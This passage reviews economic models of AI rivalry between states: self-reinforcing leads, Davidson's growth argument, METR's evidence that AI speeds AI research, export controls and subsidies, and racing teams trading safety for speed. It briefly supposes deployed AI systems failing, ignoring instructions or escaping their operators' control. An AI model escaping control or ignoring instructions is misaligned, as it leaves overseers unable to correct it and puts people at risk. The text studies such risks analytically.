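| λz | How fast the deployment gap closes as the follower adopts AI too | −0.36 to −0.09 |
| λh | How fast the hardware gap closes as the follower builds its own | −0.37 to −0.10 |
| β | How much the leader's technology gains from experience with AI in use | 0 to 1 |
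| ρ | How much better technology encourages wider use | 0 to 1 |
| τ | How strongly a shortage of hardware holds back deployment | 0.1 to 0.9 |
| μ | How much of an income lead turns into a hardware lead | 0.003 to 0.1 |

When the deployment gap exceeds the hardware gap, hardware limits how much AI the leader can run. The leader then learns only from the AI it can run, and its income lead is X + H instead of X + Z.

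### When the loop outruns diffusion

Suppose the head start is over, hardware is ample and λx is negative, so that a technology lead would shrink if nothing supported it. A deployment lead of Z adds βZ to the technology lead every year, which is enough to sustain a technology lead of βZ/|λx|. A technology lead of X in turn sustains a deployment lead of ρX/|λz|. One trip around this loop multiplies the lead by βρ/(λx·λz), and the lead grows if the result is more than 1. The condition is therefore

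βρ > λx·λz.

If λx is positive, the right-hand side is negative and the lead always grows.

When hardware is scarce, the loop runs through income instead. The leader spends its extra income on hardware, which lets it run more AI and learn more from it. With Y = X + H, the yearly change in the hardware gap becomes μX + (λh + μ)H. The same reasoning gives

βμ > λx·(λh + μ).

Sytsma illustrates the model with several imagined cases. In the "scaling wall", AI progress stalls and the follower catches up easily. In the "flywheel", technology still diffuses quickly, but using AI improves it so much that the leader pulls away. In the "stable gap", the feedback is moderate. The growth rates in this table follow from the equations, assuming that investment adjusts quickly:

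| | Scaling wall | Stable gap | Flywheel |
|---|---|---|---|
| λx, λz and λh, each | −0.25 | −0.15 | −0.20 |
| β | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| ρ | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| μ | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| Ample hardware: βρ and λx·λz | 0.005 < 0.0625 | 0.08 > 0.0225 | 0.81 > 0.04 |
| Growth of the gaps per year | −0.18 | 0.13 | 0.70 |
| Scarce hardware: βμ and λx·(λh + μ) | 0.0005 < 0.06 | 0.01 < 0.015 | 0.09 > 0.02 |
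| Growth of the gaps per year | −0.22 | −0.02 | 0.15 |

With ample hardware, the gaps between leader and follower in the scaling wall halve about every four years. In the flywheel they double every year. Because the gaps are logarithms, each doubling squares the ratio between leader and follower. A leader that starts with twice the follower's income would have four times the follower's income after one year and 16 times after two.

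The flywheel can't keep up that pace for long, because its hardware lead grows much more slowly than its deployment lead. If the leader begins 28 percent ahead on all three measures, hardware becomes the limit almost at once and the growth rate falls to 0.15. The leader then needs nearly 13 years to reach a hundred times the follower's income, instead of about three.

The gap looks stable only because hardware is scarce. With plenty of chips and electricity, the leader would pull away at 0.13 a year. With a shortage, the gap takes more than 30 years to halve, so it barely changes over the 20 years that Sytsma simulates. But if the leader put slightly more of its income into data centres, raising μ from 0.05 to 0.065, the gap would grow instead. Whether a hardware shortage restrains the leader or protects its lead therefore depends on how much the leader reinvests.

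Another case, the "intelligence explosion", has a λx of 0.1 and weak feedback of every other kind except reinvestment. Its gaps grow at only about 0.14 a year, slightly slower than the flywheel's when hardware is scarce. In this model, then, a lead can run away without self-improving AI, and self-improvement of this strength doesn't make it grow especially fast.

### Four thousand simulated rivalries

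Nobody knows the true values of most of these parameters, so Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times, choosing each value at random from its range. The runs covered four lengths of head start, with fast and slow investment for each:

| Head start | Lead dies out (fast / slow investment) | 100-fold income gap within 20 years (fast / slow) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20% / 24% | 46% / 39% |
| 6 months | 20% / 22% | 53% / 45% |
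| 12 months | 21% / 20% | 57% / 46% |
| 24 months | 22% / 20% | 62% / 58% |

In the remaining runs, the lead was self-reinforcing but had not reached 100-fold by year 20. A longer head start mainly made the growing leads larger by year 20. It hardly changed how often leads died out, because that depends on the feedback, not the size of the initial lead.

Technology was self-reinforcing (λx was positive) in 96 percent of the runs that reached a 100-fold gap, and those runs took about ten years on average to get there. In the other 4 percent (82 runs), the leader pulled away by reinvesting its income in hardware in 80 runs and by learning from deployment alone in two.

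The results depend heavily on the ranges Sytsma chose, so they don't show that the world has about an even chance of ending up with one country a hundred times richer than its rival. Sytsma drew λx evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so 62.5 percent of the draws were positive. A positive λx makes the lead grow whatever the other values are, so those runs were certain to diverge.

The results are more useful when separated by the sign of λx. The gap reached 100-fold in 78 percent of the roughly 2,500 runs with self-reinforcing technology and in about 5 percent of the roughly 1,500 runs without it. Someone who gives self-reinforcement a 10 percent chance, and accepts all the other ranges, should put the chance of a 100-fold gap at about 13 percent, not the 51 percent that the sampling gives. Sytsma describes the simulations as a map of possibilities, not a forecast.

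The limits of the range for λx are also open to question. Sytsma derives the upper limit from estimates that automating AI research would make software progress about four times as fast. He assumes that half of this progress matters for technology in general and that a quarter of the speed-up remains after diffusion, which gives a gap growing by about 0.5 a year. But in the equation λx multiplies the gap, so a λx of 0.5 produces that growth only when the leader is about 2.7 times ahead. The simulated technology gap grows more slowly than this when the lead is smaller and faster when it is larger.

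The lower limit of −0.30, at which a technology gap takes more than two years to halve, may exclude the strongest diffusion. In Li Gan's account of the American lead over China, diffusion closes about 13 percent of the gap every month, which corresponds to a λx of −1.6. With that value, even the flywheel's lead would shrink once hardware became scarce, since 0.09 is less than 0.16. Gan's figure is for AI models, and technology across a whole economy probably spreads more slowly, but a range that included −1.6 would have produced fewer runaway leads.

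Some of the outcomes called "decisive" are modest. In the runs where the lead was self-reinforcing but stayed below 100-fold, the leader's income after 20 years averaged only about 1.3 times the follower's. A follower could probably reverse a lead of that size with a determined effort, so these runs do not clearly meet Sytsma's own definition, which requires that the follower be unable to restore balance.

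### Can a follower still stop it?

Sytsma took the runs that reached a 100-fold gap and replayed them with the follower intervening once the leader's income reached five times its own. One policy, "full-stack denial", combines limits on the leader's access to advanced chips with measures that slow its construction of data centres. The other, "ecosystem containment", tries to keep the leader's AI out of other countries' markets. At medium strength, the results were:

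| | Self-reinforcing technology | No self-reinforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Denial: 100-fold gap avoided by year 20 | 6% | 68% |
| Denial: average delay in the other runs | 0.9 years | 4.9 years |
| Containment: 100-fold gap avoided by year 20 | 0.6% | 15% |
| Containment: average delay in the other runs | under 0.1 years | 0.8 years |

Sytsma concludes that a follower needs to know why the leader is pulling away before it can choose a policy. That seems right, but the contrast depends heavily on how he defined the policies. Medium denial lowers λx by 0.04, and the positive values run up to 0.50, so it turns only 8 percent of them negative. The model therefore doesn't show that every policy would fail against self-reinforcing technology, because none of the policies he tried strongly affects the self-reinforcement. The 68 percent figure is also less reliable than it looks, because it comes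 from only about 80 runs.

An outcome counted as "avoided" may only be postponed. In the flywheel case, medium denial cuts the growth rate from 0.15 to about 0.055 a year. The gap then takes about 19 years, instead of seven, to grow from fivefold to 100-fold. The intervention starts in about year 6, so the gap reaches 100-fold around year 25, after the simulation has ended.

He also concludes that acting early matters more than acting forcefully. With self-reinforcing technology, strong denial prevented about a quarter of the extreme outcomes when the follower acted at a smaller gap, compared with 12 percent at a fivefold gap. But the equations contain no threshold beyond which a lead becomes irreversible. After the head start has faded, doubling all the gaps doubles the speed at which they change, so a policy that would shrink a small lead would also shrink a huge one. Early action helps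 in the simulations because the gap to close is smaller and more time remains before year 20.

A better reason for a follower to act early is that it may later become too poor to act. Sytsma calculates that a leader with 100 times the follower's income, spending a tenth of its income on hardware, would spend ten times the follower's entire output every year. Yet in the simulation, a follower that far behind can still impose its policy at no cost and without retaliation.

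### What the equations leave out

The equations are linear, which makes growing leads more extreme. At a rate of 0.15 a year, a leader takes about four and a half years to go from ten times the follower's income to 100 times, and about another four and a half to reach 10,000 times. Real economies would reach some limit before then. Sytsma notes that if catching up became easier as the gap widened, many runaway leads would level off at a large but finite size.

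Neither side in Sytsma's model chooses how much effort to make, so the model is not a race in the game-theoretic sense. Its parameters stay fixed, even though a discouraged follower might spend less, which would widen the gap, and a comfortable leader might ease off, which would narrow it.

Sytsma also assumes that AI systems do what their operators intend. In his equations, faster deployment always helps the leader. But the country that deploys the most AI is the most exposed if the systems fail or escape control, and one serious accident could end its lead.

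The assumption that AI can replace people in every job matters less. In an appendix, Sytsma assumes instead that some of the work still needs people. Deployment then affects income differently, especially while AI is a small part of the workforce, but a lead can still grow by itself.

### Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?

Tom Davidson argues in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) that a leader might become dominant without attacking anyone or breaking any international norm. If two countries grow by 3 percent a year, the richer one stays richer by the same ratio. But if AI and robots can do all the work, a country can use its output to build more of them, and they produce more output. Growth may then speed up as an economy gets larger.

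In Davidson's simplest version, the growth rate is proportional to output, so that output after t years is Y₀/(1 − kY₀t), where Y₀ is the starting output and k sets the pace. Suppose one country starts with 60 percent of world output, another with 40 percent, and the larger one grows by 3 percent a year at first:

| Year | Larger country's output | Smaller country's output | Larger country's share | Larger country's growth rate |
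|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% | 3% |
| 20 | 150 | 67 | 69% | 7.5% |
| 30 | 600 | 100 | 86% | 30% |
| 33 | 6,000 | 118 | 98% | 300% |

Shortly after year 33 the formula gives infinite output, so it can only describe growth until the economy reaches some physical limit. The larger country gains share fastest in the last few years, when it grows far faster than any country ever has. Davidson thinks such speeds are possible but acknowledges that most economists don't expect advanced AI to accelerate growth much.

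Trade makes the argument harder because countries that trade freely grow as one economy. If the United States tried to grow on its own with its present quarter of world output, the other three-quarters could outgrow it. A country or trading bloc therefore needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest. Davidson considers this plausible for the United States. Britain's share of world output grew eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and he estimates that a similar rise would give the United States about 70 percent. (A 25 percent share can't grow eightfold, but if the ratio of US output to everyone else's grew eightfold, from 1:3 to 8:3, the US share would be 73 percent.) The United States and its allies together already have more than half.

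No country makes everything it needs, so a sudden break in trade would be expensive. Davidson replies that a country with most of the world's output could accept the loss, or use the threat of a break to negotiate better terms. If every country's output fell by two-thirds, their shares of world output would stay the same, and with very fast growth the leader would soon recover. This reply is weaker if the leader depends on a few foreign products that it can't quickly replace, such as the machines that print advanced chips, because its losses would then be larger than its rivals'.

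Davidson finds diffusion the most convincing objection. Followers can copy technologies that the leader had to invent, for instance by taking apart any robots or chips it exports. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States. American AI companies would compete to sell a German manufacturer advice on building robots, and those robots could then build more robots in Germany.

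A government could forbid such sales, but its companies would lose revenue and its people would be poorer in the short run. Davidson concludes that one country probably could outgrow the rest, but only with a large, coordinated effort to block diffusion. He thinks this is most likely if the United States and its allies try to outgrow authoritarian states, but also possible if a small group seizes power in the leading country. A bloc could also split, because members that together produce more than half of its output could later outgrow the others in the same way.

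In Sytsma's model, the leader doesn't need a majority because the follower has no outside partners whose growth it could share. Davidson's condition is more realistic for China and the United States, since both trade with the rest of the world. A runaway lead over a rival on its own would not be enough if that rival could join a larger bloc.

A temporary lead could have permanent effects if the leader used it to claim scarce resources, because those resources would already be taken by the time followers copied the technology. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth, and Davidson suggests that a country far ahead in technology might capture much of the rest. If every country could claim resources in space only in proportion to its output, the leader would keep its share but not increase it.

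### Is AI speeding up AI research?

Both arguments are more plausible if AI helps to improve AI, and the evidence that it does became much stronger in late 2026. Staff from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks at the AI company Anthropic, interviewing employees and examining internal data. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

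The speed-up was 1.9-fold on an index of test results (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that faster growth in computing power doesn't explain it. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

Outsiders can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep out details that could speed up other developers. This secrecy is an attempt to slow diffusion, which suggests Anthropic believes rivals could quickly copy some of its methods.

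Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for dramatic acceleration. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the company reaches this threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. Cotra judged from METR's findings that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. A few days earlier, the company had said in a securities filing only that it might cross it soon.

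*Research acceleration* (November 2026), which presents OpenAI's own measurements, reports that coding agents are accelerating the company's research but still perform unevenly.

Such uneven abilities limit the overall speed-up. If AI makes half of a research project ten times faster and leaves the other half unchanged, the whole project goes only 1.8 times as fast. OpenAI's earlier *Research acceleration* (September 2026) similarly says that overall progress will probably not keep pace with the amount of code its researchers write or the number of experiments they run.

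This is good evidence that AI speeds up AI research, but a lead grows by itself only if the leader gains more speed from its AI than the follower gains from its own. When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration was 1.4-fold, less than Anthropic's 1.9. The difference might reflect a leader pulling ahead, but METR offered other explanations, including that Anthropic's earlier results may have understated its models' abilities.

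METR's figures allow a rough estimate of the self-reinforcement that diffusion would have to overcome. In one year, Anthropic made progress that would have taken about two years at the old pace, and its speed doubled. If AI caused four-fifths of that increase, it raised the speed by about 0.4 of the old pace for each year's worth of progress. A developer one year's worth of progress ahead of its rival would then gain a further 0.4 years' worth over the next year, so without diffusion its lead would grow by about 40 percent a year, or a little over 3 percent a month. Even if Anthropic's speed had tripled, the upper end of what METR considered plausible, the lead would grow by only about 4.4 percent a month.

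Gan's estimate that diffusion closes about 13 percent of the gap each month is three to four times as large, which suggests that AI leads are not yet growing by themselves. That could change as AI takes over more of the research. The speed-up may grow, and diffusion may weaken because fewer people would know the secrets that rivals now obtain by hiring and spying, and because a company could keep its best research models for its own use.

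## Subsidies and denial of technology

A government can influence a race by raising research effort at home, usually with subsidies, or by lowering the rival's effort, usually with export controls. These controls forbid its companies to sell certain products to the rival. Both policies can work, but subsidies encourage the rival to subsidise too, and export controls give it a reason to make the restricted products itself.

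### How a subsidy moves profit home

*International R&D Rivalry and Industrial Strategy* (Barbara Spencer and James Brander, 1983) explains why a government might subsidise a firm that already does as much research as is profitable. The subsidy commits the firm to doing more research. Its foreign competitor then expects to sell less and cuts its own research, and some of its profit moves to the subsidised firm.

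Suppose one firm in each of two countries sells the same product to a third country, at a price of 16 minus their total output. Each unit costs 6 to make, and a firm that spends x² on research lowers this cost by x. The firms choose their research first and their output afterwards. A country's income is its firm's profit minus the cost of any subsidy:

| | Research spending (home / foreign) | Income (home / foreign) |
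|---|---|---|
| Neither subsidises | 8.2 / 8.2 | 10.2 / 10.2 |
| Only the home country subsidises | 19.8 / 4.9 | 11.1 / 6.2 |
| Both subsidise | 13.2 / 13.2 | 7.4 / 7.4 |

(Each subsidy is the best one for that country, given what the other government does.)

The home firm couldn't get the same result by announcing that it would spend 19.8. If the foreign firm believed the announcement and cut its spending to 4.9, the unsubsidized home firm would profit most by spending only 9.7. The foreign firm knows this, so it would ignore the announcement.

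Each government gains by subsidising whether or not the other does, but when both subsidise, both countries end up poorer than if neither had. Customers in the third country gain 4.6 from the lower price, but the two producing countries together lose 5.5. The two governments would do best to tax research, which would raise each country's income to 12.5.

### When the result changes

A subsidy shifts profit to the home country only if the foreign firm responds by spending less, and in the lottery contest it barely cuts its spending. With a stake of 100, if a subsidy raises the home firm's spending from 25 to 36, the foreign firm's best reply falls only from 25 to 24. The home country's expected payoff, after paying for the subsidy, falls from 25 to 24, while the foreign country's falls from 25 to 16. A government that cares enough about its rival's losses would therefore still subsidise.

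Another condition is that foreign research harms the home country, which may not hold in markets with network effects, such as social networks. Hashimzade and Sun (2026), in *Revisiting Strategic Protectionism in Network Markets*, model a home country whose consumers buy from one domestic and one foreign firm. Both governments subsidise research, and the home government can also tax or subsidise imports. Buyers ignore the benefit their purchases bring to other users, so without subsidies they buy too little.

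The outcome depends on b, which is how much each unit in use raises what buyers will pay, and on how closely the products compete. If the products don't compete at all, the home government's best subsidy for cost-cutting research covers 1/(1 + 2(1 − b)) of the cost. This share is a third when there are no network effects (b = 0) and half when b is 0.5.

When the products are moderately close substitutes, the foreign country is worse off than it would be without any policies, however strong the network effects. When the products hardly compete, or when each makes the other more useful, strong network effects can leave both countries better off. This happens more easily when research improves products than when it cuts costs. These welfare results come from numerical examples that Hashimzade and Sun did not fit to any real industry.

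The mutual gain is unlikely in frontier AI. American and Chinese models are close substitutes, and Furman and others see few network effects among them. When products are substitutes, both countries gain only if the importing country subsidises its rival's products, which neither government is likely to do. The argument applies better to products that work together, such as one country's batteries and another's car software.

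Subsidies can also benefit a country without shifting any profit from foreign firms, because they increase innovation. *Innovation and Trade Policy in a Globalized World* uses a model to suggest that the research tax credit the United States introduced in 1981 was an effective response to foreign competition, with substantial long-run gains. Higher tariffs would have helped only in the very short run, and only if no other country retaliated.

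### The case for denial

Sytsma's simulations had a follower trying to restrain a leader, but in practice it is usually the leader that controls exports. Its case rests on four premises:

1. The control reduces the follower's supply of hardware.
2. Having less hardware slows the follower's progress.
3. The leader's lost sales slow its own progress by less.
4. The follower can't replace the missing products before the delay has served its purpose.

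Reasonable evidence suggests that export controls disrupt supply. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) cites observers who report that Chinese chipmakers face equipment shortages, severe bottlenecks and limited yields of usable chips. *Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024) matches the 732 Chinese organisations on US government restriction lists with records of which companies supply which. American suppliers stopped selling to the listed firms and also dropped some unlisted Chinese customers, probably for fear that these would pass the goods on.

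Firms listed under American export controls found new suppliers in China, and their existing suppliers outside the United States earned more. Chinese chipmakers, for example, bought more lithography machines from the Dutch company ASML, until the Dutch government restricted these sales several years later under American pressure. One country's export controls may therefore do little unless the other producing countries adopt them too.

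A hardware shortage slows the follower less when most of its progress comes from diffusion. In the earlier example of Gan's equation, a follower 6 points behind gets four-fifths of its progress from diffusion. A 40 percent cut in compute would slow its own research by about 23 percent. If the leader kept gaining one point a month, the gap would widen only to 6.3 points, because a larger gap leaves more to copy. The catch-up time would rise from 12 months to 14.

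A follower that relied entirely on its own research would fall another 2.7 points behind every year. Chip controls therefore achieve more if the leader can also limit distillation and other leaks. The example probably understates the effect of the controls on a follower that copies, since copying also takes compute.

### What controls cost the leader

Crosignani and colleagues compared American firms that had supplied Chinese customers newly placed under American export controls with similar firms in the same industry that had not. The affected firms' share prices fell by an average of 2.5 percent relative to what market movements implied, a loss of $857 million for the average firm and $130 billion in total. Their revenue, profitability and employment also fell, and over the next three years they did not find replacement customers in the United States or in friendly countries.

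*Decoupling Risks* (2025), by ITIF, a Washington research institute that wants to keep chip controls to a minimum, argues that lost sales leave American chipmakers less to invest in research. Crosignani and colleagues found no significant fall in capital spending, which suggests that the affected firms still had good long-term prospects, but capital spending is separate from research spending.

The $130 billion is also not an estimate of the cost of chip controls alone, because it covers every kind of listed organisation, including universities and telecommunications companies, and the data end too early to show most of the effects of the broad chip controls that began in October 2022. If AI chips are scarce, a chipmaker can sell to American laboratories what it would have sold to China, so it loses little revenue and the laboratories gain compute.

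### Does denial make the follower innovate?

When imports disappear, domestic producers have more customers and so more reason to do research. But they also lose the chance to learn from foreign products. Ma, Wang and Zhu (2025), in *Trade War and Technology Rivalry*, built a model with both effects. From several decades of patent citations, they estimate that a 10 percent fall in trade reduces the flow of knowledge between two countries by about 3 percent. They then simulate American export controls on China as a tax on exports from six industries with military uses:

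| Change in percent | 30% export tax | 100% export tax |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese research, computers and electronics | −1.2 | −2.5 |
| Chinese technology, computers and electronics | −2.2 | −4.6 |
| US research, computers and electronics | −1.1 | −1.0 |
| US technology, computers and electronics | −0.1 | +0.3 |
| China's real income | −0.39 | −0.82 |
| US real income | −0.06 | −0.05 |

Ma and colleagues emphasise that controls increase research in most of the targeted Chinese industries. But research falls in computers and electronics, which includes chips, so their model gives little support to the fear that chip controls will spur Chinese innovation. The true American loss is probably larger than the model implies, because it treats the controls as an export tax, which raises revenue for the United States, while a ban raises none. The model also leaves out AI research, which needs chips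 however well Chinese engineers understand them.

Measured evidence on Chinese innovation comes mainly from the opposite of denial, China's opening to trade. Ma and colleagues cite one study that found import competition reduced innovation by Chinese firms, and another that found joining the World Trade Organization in 2001 raised productivity in Chinese manufacturing. If both effects work in reverse, denial would make Chinese firms do more research but leave them less productive. In AI, controls have not stopped China from keeping pace, but nobody can observe how much closer it would be without them.

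Substitutes may limit how long denial works. Suppose a control cuts the follower's supply of new hardware by 40 percent in the first year, and domestic production then closes a quarter of the remaining shortfall each year. Over five years the follower loses about 1.2 years' worth of hardware, but by the sixth year the shortfall is only 9 percent.

If the leader waits instead, the follower has less reason to hurry, and might reduce its dependence by only a tenth each year. A control that began in the sixth year would then cut the follower's supply by 24 percent, although it would also have accumulated more chips by then. A leader should impose controls now if it expects the next five years to decide the race, but may do better to keep selling if it expects the critical period to come later.

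### Why a state might want its rival to innovate less

In most trade models, a country benefits when foreigners become more productive, because its imports become cheaper. Bai, Jin and Lu (2025) show in *Technological rivalry and optimal dynamic policy in an open economy* that a country can also gain by steering what foreigners invent, even if its own markets work perfectly. A chip exporter benefits if its rival's researchers work on textiles instead of chips, because its chips then keep their price and the textiles it imports become cheaper. A tariff on the rival's chips encourages this shift by making chip research less profitable for the rival.

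In an earlier draft, Bai and colleagues applied the argument to a world in which the United States and China both export chips to other countries. In that case, each raises its tariffs on the other's chips. The draft also connects denial with subsidies, because a government that can't commit to its future trade policy subsidises its own research, partly to make the rival do less research. If the rival retaliates with tariffs of its own, both countries lose.

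These motives are purely economic, and they do not always favour restrictions. *Technology, Geopolitics, and Trade* finds no reason for the United States to impose export controls if only consumption counts. In *Optimal Trade Policy with International Technology Diffusion*, Bai, Jin and colleagues (2024) find that a country should lower its taxes on exports to a trading partner if it benefits from the partner's productivity and its exports help the partner learn.

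In Ma and colleagues' model, a United States that cared only about its own income would subsidise electronics exports to China by 65 percent, because the larger market would pay for more American research. The subsidy would raise American income by 3.95 percent and China's by 6.49 percent. They also report that if the United States values China's losses as well, with a weight of one-tenth, it instead imposes prohibitive export taxes, which raise its own income by 1.43 percent and lower China's by 1.05 percent.

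Ma and colleagues' own numbers don't support this reversal. With a weight of one-tenth on relative power, the subsidies score 3.95 − 0.65 = 3.30 and the prohibitive taxes score 1.43 + 0.11 = 1.54. The taxes score higher only if the weight exceeds about one-third, so denial can be rational in this model only for a government that cares about relative power much more than Ma and colleagues assume.

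A control can also serve as a threat. Christopher Clayton, Matteo Maggiori and Jesse Schreger model a dominant country that wins concessions from others by threatening to cut off products they can't easily replace. As Crosignani and colleagues summarise the argument, restrictions can be in the dominant country's interest even if they destroy some value for its own firms. Countries that fear such threats make themselves less dependent, at some cost to their own economies. Each country may gain by doing this alone, but if many do it, trade breaks up more than is good for them as a group. A leader that cuts off supplies also gives up the threat of doing so, which is another reason to wait.

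### The cost of decoupling

If controls and countermeasures keep spreading, the world economy could divide into blocs that hardly trade with each other. *The Impact of Geopolitical Conflicts on Trade, Growth, and Innovation* (Góes and Bekkers, 2023) simulates a split between a Western and an Eastern bloc, grouping countries by how similar their foreign policies are. In the model, producers learn from the goods they import, and they learn more from goods that come from more productive countries.

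A complete split reduces welfare by as much as 12 percent in some regions. The largest losses are in poorer regions that would no longer learn from richer ones. If the split affects only electronic equipment, the losses range from 0.4 to 1.9 percent. The losses would be much smaller if trade did not spread ideas. Similarly, Ma and colleagues find that the 30 percent export tax costs China 0.39 percent of its income in their full model but only 0.03 percent when technology is fixed.

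This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because both models use Buera and Oberfield's account of how ideas spread. If ideas spread mainly through publications, hiring and downloadable models, as they often do in AI, blocking trade in goods would block less learning than either economic model implies.

### Compute prices and safety

Subsidies and controls also change what developers pay for compute, and this can affect how much they spend on safety. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model developers that buy compute and divide it between performance and safety. If a developer uses X for performance and Y for safety, then

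performance p = B·X^β and safety s = A·Y^α·p^(−θ).

A and B measure how productive the developer is, α and β measure how fast safety and performance grow with compute, and θ measures how much harder a system is to make safe as its performance rises. Each developer's chance of winning is its share of total performance, and its chance of not causing a disaster is s/(1 + s). A disaster cancels the prize and harms everyone.

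For identical developers, more expensive compute makes a disaster less likely if θ is greater than α/β, and more likely if θ is less than α/β. Suppose α and β are both 0.5, so the threshold is 1, and each of two developers has an 80 percent chance of avoiding a disaster. The chance that neither causes one is then 64 percent. If a higher price makes both halve the compute they use for each purpose, that chance rises to 72 percent when θ is 2 but falls to 59 percent when θ is 0.5. Nobody has measured θ for advanced AI, so it is uncertain whether cheaper compute raises or lowers the risk.

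A small subsidy for only one developer may increase the danger by intensifying the competition. A very large one leaves the other developers practically unable to compete, so the subsidised developer can afford to spend heavily on safety. The safety benefit depends on the prize being fixed, because a developer that also valued performance for its own sake might keep pursuing more performance.

Jensen and colleagues find that subsidizing the more careful developer can reduce safety if it is only somewhat more careful than its competitor, because the competitor cuts corners to keep up. They checked their results by solving the model for many combinations of values, but did not prove them mathematically.

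An export control resembles a price increase for only one developer. Jensen and colleagues find that if one developer's price stays fixed while the other's falls from a high level, safety at first declines unless θ is low. This suggests that raising one rival's price by denying it compute can reduce the danger as well as slow that rival down. But the model has a single round and developers in it can't build substitutes, so it can't show whether the gain in safety would outlast the shortage.

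## Trading safety for speed

Rivals developing a dangerous technology can get ahead by taking fewer precautions as well as by spending more. How much risk they accept depends on who would suffer from an accident. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) cite the US military, which moved rapidly from biplanes to jets during the Second World War. Aviation accidents on American soil killed more than 15,000 people, so the harm fell on the country that hurried. A *shared hazard*, by contrast, is a danger that one rival's development creates for all of them, such as a pathogen that escapes from a weapons laboratory and crosses borders.

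Suppose hurrying gives a state an advantage over its rival that it values at 10, but adds 4 percentage points to the chance of a disaster that would do 150 in damage to each state. The expected damage to each is 6, so the state gains 4 by hurrying. It would not hurry if it also had to bear its rival's 6. The rival faces the same choice. If both hurry, neither gains an advantage, the chance of disaster rises by 8 points, and each ends up 12 worse off than if neither had hurried.

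Holding back doesn't protect a state from a disaster that its rival causes. An ordinary investor can lose only what it has put in, so waiting is usually better when the outcome is very uncertain. In *The Suicide Region*, Tan tries to explain why the United States and China are instead accelerating their investment in AI while acknowledging that this could end in catastrophe. His model is a preemption game in which the losses from failure can far exceed the money invested.

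### How careful to be

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman 2013; journal version 2016) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s builds its AI first. That AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if another team's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster. The number e is the *enmity* between the teams, or how much worse off a team is when a rival's AI works instead of its own. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

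Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader's exceeds the follower's by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can overtake only by choosing less than s − Δ. Its payoff is almost s − Δ if it overtakes and (1 − e)s if it lets the leader win. The follower therefore stays behind only if s is no higher than Δ/e, so the leader chooses Δ/e (or 1, if Δ is greater than e). With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70 percent. Halving the enmity lowers that chance to 40 percent.

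Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability, and for teams that don't know even that. They consider the last case close to the state of AI research at the time, when organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when capability ranges from 0 to 2:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows all |
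|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In this model, the danger rises with more enmity, more teams, and more information about the teams' positions. A team that knows nothing about its position has an average chance of winning, so it has more to lose by being careless than a team that knows it is weak and unlikely to win. When every team knows everyone's position, a leader with a close rival has to take more risks to stay ahead.

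When capability varies little and enmity is low, however, teams that know everyone's capability take less risk than teams that know only their own. If capability ranges only from 0 to 0.5, two teams with an enmity of 0.5 have a 67 percent chance of disaster when they know each other's capability and a 78 percent chance when each knows only its own. Additional teams can also make the race slightly safer when capability varies a lot and each team knows only its own, because the best of five teams is unlikely to be weak.

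### Does safety have to cost speed?

The term c − s implies that every precaution slows a team down. A commenter in *ai arms race*, a LessWrong forum discussion of the model, suggests that teams may have to make AI safe in some respects for it to be effective in the real world. If so, a team will do some of the safety work simply because it wants to win.

The model can accommodate this objection. If each unit of safety reduces performance by only half a unit, the effect is the same as doubling the range of capability. For two teams with an enmity of 1, the chance of disaster then falls from 42 to 23 percent if they know each other's capabilities, and from 33 to 8 percent if each knows only its own. If safety leaves performance unchanged or improves it, every team chooses complete safety, and the race adds no danger.

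Rendall and colleagues take the opposite view, that developing AGI without regard for safety is faster and easier than developing it safely. Stafford and colleagues accept that the design giving a state the greatest advantage may also be the safest in some respects, but still expect a trade-off between advantage and safety in others. President Eisenhower, for example, let American commanders in Europe use nuclear weapons against a Soviet invasion without asking him first, in case communications failed. He knew this made an accidental war more likely.

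Both sides are probably right about different kinds of safety work. Customers notice when an AI system ignores instructions, so a company has a commercial reason to fix that. They don't notice a small chance that the system will escape control, and a developer that waits for more tests loses time whatever the tests show. The trade-off between safety and speed is therefore likely to be greatest for rare disasters, which these models describe. But the models assume the trade-off and don't measure it, so their percentages aren't forecasts.

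### When the follower gambles

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each team makes a single decision, whereas Stafford and colleagues let two states wait and learn. Each state has one of three levels of knowledge about a new technology, and in every period it has some chance of moving up a level. It can deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, deploy a weaker version that it understands better, or wait. More powerful versions are more likely to win but more likely to cause a disaster. A state that reaches the highest level can win without risk. A state's payoff is 0 if it wins and −e if it loses, where e is the enmity, and both states receive −1 if there is a disaster.

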